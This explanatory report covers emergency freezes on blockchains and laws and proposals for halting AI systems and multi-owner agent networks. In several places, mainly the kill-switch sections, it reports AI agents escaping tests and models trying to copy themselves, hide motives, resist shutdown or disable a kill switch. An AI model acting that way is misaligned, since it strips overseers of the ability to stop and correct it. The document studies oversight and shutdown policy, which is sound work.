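On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and moved some of it to Ethereum. The *validators*, who run the computers that process Sui's transactions, then refused any transaction from the thief's wallets. This trapped $162 million while the rest of the network kept running.

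The validators could block the thief but could not give the money back, because only the thief's key could move it. Returning it required a change to Sui's rules, and Cetus asked for a vote on that. Votes counted in proportion to *stake*, the coins that holders deposit with validators. ForkLog reports that the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, did not vote, to stay neutral.

Validators with 90.9% of all stake voted yes, according to the Sui Foundation, so turnout was at least that high. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the organisers had scheduled a week of voting but closed it on 29 May, after two days, because support was so strong. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the money went into a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the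 security auditor OtterSec, to stay there until Cetus could repay its users.

Closing a vote early is harmless when the remaining votes can't change the result, although it shortens the time for objections. Here the freeze had removed the urgency, because the thief could do nothing with the $162 million and waiting a few more days would have done the victims little harm.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) found the same division of labour in other cases. They catalogued 705 blockchain thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026 and checked the timing of 52 interventions in detail.

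| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain the damage | Success at containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people with keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| An appointed or elected council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| Voters | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Voting isn't the best defence, although the last column makes it look that way. There are only five voting cases, and Elem and Talmon point out that the voters mostly decided what to do after somebody else had contained the theft or negotiated with the thief. The times start from the first credible alert, so they leave out however long the attack went unnoticed.

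Elem and Talmon also compared narrow interventions, such as blocking one account, with broad ones, such as halting a whole network. The narrow ones worked about as well and were slightly faster. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to freeze one agent instead of many, but narrow freezes may have been possible only in the easier incidents.

### Councils that can act before a vote

Arbitrum has a standing Security Council for emergencies, whereas Sui's validators improvised. The council's 12 members serve for about two years, and token holders elect half of them each year. Any nine members can change the network's software immediately, without a vote or a timelock. The constitution allows this only in a true security emergency, and the council must then publish a full report of what it did and why. Routine changes also need nine members and don't require a vote, but they still go through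 the 18-day wait.

Because any action needs the approval of nine of the twelve members, four can block it by refusing or being unavailable. This is why the constitution advises against electing more than three people from one organisation. If each member were reachable within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least nine would be reachable 79% of the time, and at least seven 98% of the time.

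The council's own notices show that its speed varies widely. In October 2025 it repaired a software fault about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation raised it, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026 it took almost three days to deal with a flaw in Arbitrum's timelock, according to a notice with the same title (2026). No money was at risk either time, so the members may have chosen to be careful.

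Token holders can remove a council member if at least five-sixths of the votes cast are in favour and enough people take part. Nine council members can also expel a colleague. Token holders can abolish the council's powers only through the full constitutional procedure, so a council that misused its power could act many times before their decision took effect.

On 18 April 2026 a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues a token backed by ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Two to three days later, at 11:26 p.m. US Eastern time, the council used its powers to freeze 30,766 ETH of the stolen funds, worth $71 million. Its notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates the freeze to 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported it at 12:26 a.m. that day, so it must have happened late on the 20th.

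The council went further than Sui's validators. It installed a function that could impersonate any sender, used it to move the thief's ETH to an address nobody controls, and removed the function, all in one step. After that, only a vote could release the ETH.

The council acted again on 30 October, after a theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. It froze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens. 蕃新聞 (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reports that Binance asked for the funds back on 5 November and expected the procedure to take about 49 days.

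| Case | Freeze | Decision on the assets |
|---|---|---|
| Sui, theft on 22 May 2025 | Soon enough to trap 73% of the money | Vote closed on 29 May |
| Arbitrum, theft on 18 April 2026 | 20 April, 24% of the money | Vote due to end on 28 May, then about 18 days of waiting |
| Arbitrum, Binance theft of October 2026 | 30 October | Vote due to end on 4 December, then about 18 days of waiting |

By 3 December, 160.6 million votes favoured returning Binance's assets, more than the 150 million needed for a valid result, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

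Long public votes give people time to catch mistakes. During the vote on the Kelp ETH, a delegate noticed that the software would transfer 0.05 ETH less than the council had frozen. The difference turned out to be a transaction fee of about a hundred dollars. With enough time, a reader that careful might also have noticed the problem with Beanstalk's proposal.

Slow decisions suit ether because it does not deteriorate while frozen, but a café whose purchasing agent is frozen for seven weeks would run out of milk on the second day. An agent collective could copy the fast freeze, but it would need a much quicker way to unfreeze agents that have done nothing wrong.

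### Whether anyone should have such a power

Users who replied to the council's notice mostly thanked it, but several asked what would stop it from doing the same to an innocent person. One of them, Robby Greenfield, called the freeze the right decision but pointed out that nothing built in restricts the power to impersonate any address to cases of theft. Another user complained that the council had not published criteria for using this power or disclosed whether any authority had asked for the freeze.

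Issuers already use freezes for purposes other than recovering stolen money. Elem and Talmon report that in January 2026 Tether, which issues a digital dollar, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. Attackers can also gain control of keys. In October 2024, attackers compromised the devices holding the keys of Radiant Capital, a lending service, and took $50 million. Radiant's council then paused the service in under two hours, which supports keeping emergency keys separate from everyday ones.

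The defence is that a vote alone would have saved almost nothing. Compound's users agreed on the repair and still watched most of the exposed money leave. Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as a formula, which for a single type of incident becomes

expected cost = standing cost + chance of an incident × (time to contain it × damage per minute + disruption)

The standing cost is the trust a network loses because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a theft that drains $1 million a minute from a network holding $200 million. A council that takes 75 minutes to act would limit the loss to $75 million, while the network would lose everything during a week-long vote. Compared with the vote, the council saves an average of $6.25 million a year (5% of $125 million), so it is worth having if lost trust and extra disruption cost less than that.

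Without the $200 million cap that I added to the example's assumptions, the formula's loss from a slow vote would grow without limit. The standing cost is harder to estimate. Elem and Talmon base their estimate partly on the tone of 271 online posts, which was almost exactly neutral on average.

Narrower powers reduce the danger. The Security Council of ENS DAO, which manages names for blockchain addresses, can only cancel malicious proposals, and needs four of its eight members to agree. Such a council could have stopped Beanstalk's attacker if there had been a delay after the vote, but it could not have fixed Compound's bug. An attacker who took control of the council could block every proposal, including one to abolish it, so ENS DAO lets anyone remove the council's power after two years.

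An expiry date can also remove a power while it is still needed. Balancer, an exchange, set the power to pause some of its trading pools to expire. When an attack came in November 2025, its team paused the newer pools but could not pause older ones whose pause period had run out. Voters could prevent this by renewing the power before it lapses, if they remember to do so.

A freeze can also attract legal orders. On 25 April, five days after the council froze the Kelp ETH, Aave Labs and others proposed using the ETH to compensate the victims, as Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) recounts. On 30 April the lawyer Charles Gerstein posted a restraining notice in the same discussion, barring the DAO from moving the ETH under threat of contempt of court. His clients hold US court judgments against North Korea for more than $870 million plus interest, and the notice treats the stolen ETH as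 North Korean property.

According to the Arbitrum Foundation, the court later let the vote go ahead on condition that the ETH went to Aave LLC, a company that agreed to obey the same restraint. L2BEAT, a research group that voted in favour, argued in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion that nobody had compelled the DAO to choose this course. That is true of the vote itself, but the notice had ruled out the original plan. Another delegate supported the new plan because the notice left no better option.

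Serving such a notice would have been useless while the thief held the ETH, but once the council took control of it, the creditors had someone to serve. Binance's request shows that everyone involved now understands this. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that Binance promised to cover the council members' legal costs without limit, and that the transfer must wait if a court forbids it. An Abu Dhabi court had already named the Arbitrum Foundation in an order dated 18 November.

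Most networks have no agreed way to confirm or reverse an emergency action. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for another blockchain, lists this as an open question. A simple rule would make a freeze lapse after a set time unless voters extend it, so those who want to keep it would have to win a vote. On Arbitrum, frozen assets stay where they are until a vote succeeds. That is reasonable for a thief's wallet, but it would be harsh on the owner of an agent frozen by mistake.

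## Laws and court orders that can stop an AI system

A US judge can order a company to stop an activity before hearing the company's side, but the order soon expires unless someone renews it. American lawmakers are now drafting emergency powers for AI, and one bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, has no such time limit.

### Restraining orders

A *temporary restraining order* forbids some conduct until a judge can hold a proper hearing. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without notifying the other side if the applicant swears to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the court could hear both parties. An order issued this way lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it by a similar period for good cause. The court must hold a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction as soon as it can,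 and the other side can give two days' notice and ask the court to lift the order. A private applicant must normally put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

The procedure can be quick. In a dispute over federal funding described in the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report 2026* (2026), the state sued on 8 January, had a restraining order the next day and won an injunction the following month. But in one day, the marketplace's 200 agents, each taking 3 actions a minute, would take 864,000 actions. A court order is therefore more useful against conduct that would otherwise go on for weeks.

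The order binds the parties, their staff, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. If a court told the roaster to stop its agent from sending invoices, the order would not bind the dairy unless it was knowingly helping the roaster. Courts can also bind unidentified people. Perez describes an English case in which the High Court prohibited unknown people from distributing intimate images from a woman's missing phone.

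The closest precedent for agents with many owners is probably the *botnet*, a network of infected computers that belong to different people but are controlled by one criminal. In 2011 a US court let the government take over the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet and send infected computers a command to stop running the program. Investigators first have to find a central point of control, as Perez notes, and agents that interact directly with each other may not have one.

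### An export order that halted two models

The US government has stopped two leading AI models without any law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to act.

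The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards, but it never published the order or explained its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the bypass.

The halt was fast, and the restart depended on a specific repair, which most procedures in this field don't require. But the order affected far more people than it targeted. Any agent that relied on either model lost access to it, whatever the agent was doing.

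### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an explicit power to order an AI system halted. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, but only if the company sells access to the system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

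Such a company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to use these controls after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

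- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is very broad. Read literally, it could include a shopping agent that pursues the wrong goal, and only the requirement that an order be proportionate would prevent a shutdown of the model over a trivial error. Yet the Secretary could not act on a threat, however serious, until an incident had occurred.

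It must also have occurred outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack behind the bill began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines one kind of testing, *red-teaming*, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and officials should not have to settle whether the exemption applies during an emergency.

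A company would have to comply with the order "as soon as practicable" and preserve the model's weights, so even a full shutdown would be closer to a freeze than to termination. Within 48 hours, the company could ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the court would have no deadline to rule. The bill has no rule about when an order ends or what the company must prove before it restarts the model.

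A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A product that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in that much daily, so a company that earned more from its model might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, but by then Democrats will have the House majority and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among them.

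### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to maintain the ability to shut them down completely, have safety plans and undergo outside audits, according to the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea of an AI "kill switch". The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not itself require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of mind to public alarm over agents that had broken out of tests.

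*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names four expert advisers on a report that proposes an emergency shutdown power for the state. They are Jason Goldman, a former White House and technology executive, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

California's proposed trigger is based on anticipated harm, unlike the federal bill's. State officials could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency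 office would investigate afterwards.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would step in when a company refuses to contain its system, so the developer would have the first chance to act. This avoids unnecessary orders, but officials would need time to establish that the company had refused or failed.

The report also proposes cutting the time companies have to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Faster reporting may matter as much as the shutdown power, because officials need to know about an incident before they can respond to it.

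The recommendations don't have legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

### Stop provisions in other countries

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply while the system is running.

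Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure. The provider must build the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can order anyone to press the stop button. National authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, but they may give the company up to 15 working days to act when a system breaks the rules.

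Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The café's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, whichever date applies.

South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law surveyed. Perez doubts that South Korea's law would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and none is set up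 to use it.

### Agents with several owners

| Law or proposal | Who can order the halt | What must be shown | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restraining order | A judge | Immediate, irreparable harm | The defendant and anyone knowingly helping |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | A large AI company |
| California's proposal | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | The developer |
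| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | No set evidence | That system |
| South Korea | Head of a central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Developers, providers and users |
| Vietnam | State agencies | A serious incident | The system involved |

Perez found no instrument that fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, and the Kill Switch Act does not explain it either. How well each law would handle the café and its trading partners depends largely on what their agents have in common.

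If all five agents run on one company's model, the American bill could be used to stop them through that company, regardless of who owns them. Shutting down the model would also stop every unrelated agent that uses it. The power to suspend a "use pattern" is more promising, because the company could block every account involved in the same harmful activity without affecting its other customers, but it would need to recognise the pattern across accounts that look unrelated.

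If the agents run on three companies' models, the Secretary would need three orders. Those orders might not cover an agent on a freely downloadable model, since the small firm running it would earn far less than $500 million. Korea's law could reach such a firm directly because it covers users, but officials would have to find and contact each firm. California's report also calls for developers to work out containment procedures with cloud providers, including ways to disable autonomous agents. A cloud company could stop an agent running on its servers even if the agent's owner doesn't respond.

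### What 1,213 incidents can show

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice, using the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the coding rules, then had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. Another 187 were excluded because AI was only incidental to the harm.

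For each remaining incident, the models recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. If there was no way to stop it, they also recorded whether the technology or the legal authority was missing. Rules fixed in advance settled most disagreements, and Perez resolved those that involved autonomous systems or physical harm.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The other 632, or 52% of all incidents, had no usable stop, because legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

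The totals conceal large differences between types of system, which become clear when the published rates are converted back into counts.

| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only produces an output | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Acts with little supervision | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
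| All | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Among systems that act with little supervision, missing legal authority was the least common reason that nobody stopped an incident. It accounted for 5 of the 82 unstopped incidents, while in 47 a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. OpenAI's on-call staff also could have ended the test on 27 June but let it continue. A new power to order a halt would do little in such cases, although a duty to use existing controls might help.

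The coding can't support much more than that. The two models agreed on feasibility only 60% of the time, a score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap.

The overall finding also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, while acknowledging that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. The finding would reverse if 191 of the 506 legal gaps were technical instead, and informational harms alone account for 236 of the 506.

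It is also unclear what counts as a "stop". The coders counted Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child, because the harm was already complete. The difference between the two cases is hard to see. The coders also never classed a stop as impossible in principle, which suggests that they classed many stops as possible that would have been very hard to build.

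The database probably also misses many successful stops, because a system that somebody switches off in time rarely makes the news. It contains little about groups of agents. Only 6 of the 30 technical gaps in the third row involved software agents, while most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, and the data end before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Disruption, feasibility and abuse

Hospitals, banks and other services that rely on a model can fail when it is halted. The Kill Switch Act would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the model or returning customers to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version works well only for customers who have tested it.

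Kay (2026) reports in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the bill, each company would carry out an order on its own systems instead of relying on a single button. A company can cut off its servers without the model's cooperation, so this should work for a model that exists only on those servers. But California's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

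Governments could also abuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason for its article *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies will meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

The June order against Anthropic weakens the argument for having no law, because the government acted anyway, without a published test or legal basis. Anthropic opposed that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The bill would at least require a defined incident and a report to Congress. It would protect companies better if emergency orders, like restraining orders, expired after 14 days unless a judge renewed them.

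### Testing the stop before an emergency

A company can have a kill switch for years without knowing whether it works. California's report would have independent bodies regularly test shutdown procedures, including whether a model can resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to another server.

Teams of agents would need a stand-down drill as well. On the café's marketplace, the operator might run the drill on a copy of the system with dummy payments. The operator would order a halt during ordinary trading, then measure the time until the last payment, booking or message. The evidence should come from the test bank and carrier, not from the agents. The operator should also wait to see whether any program restarts a stopped agent, and then practise restarting the agents.

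The roaster and the dairy would also have to take part, and neither has an obvious reason to spend an afternoon on it. The marketplace could make participation a condition of trading. That would give it a power over all five owners that none of these laws clearly provides.
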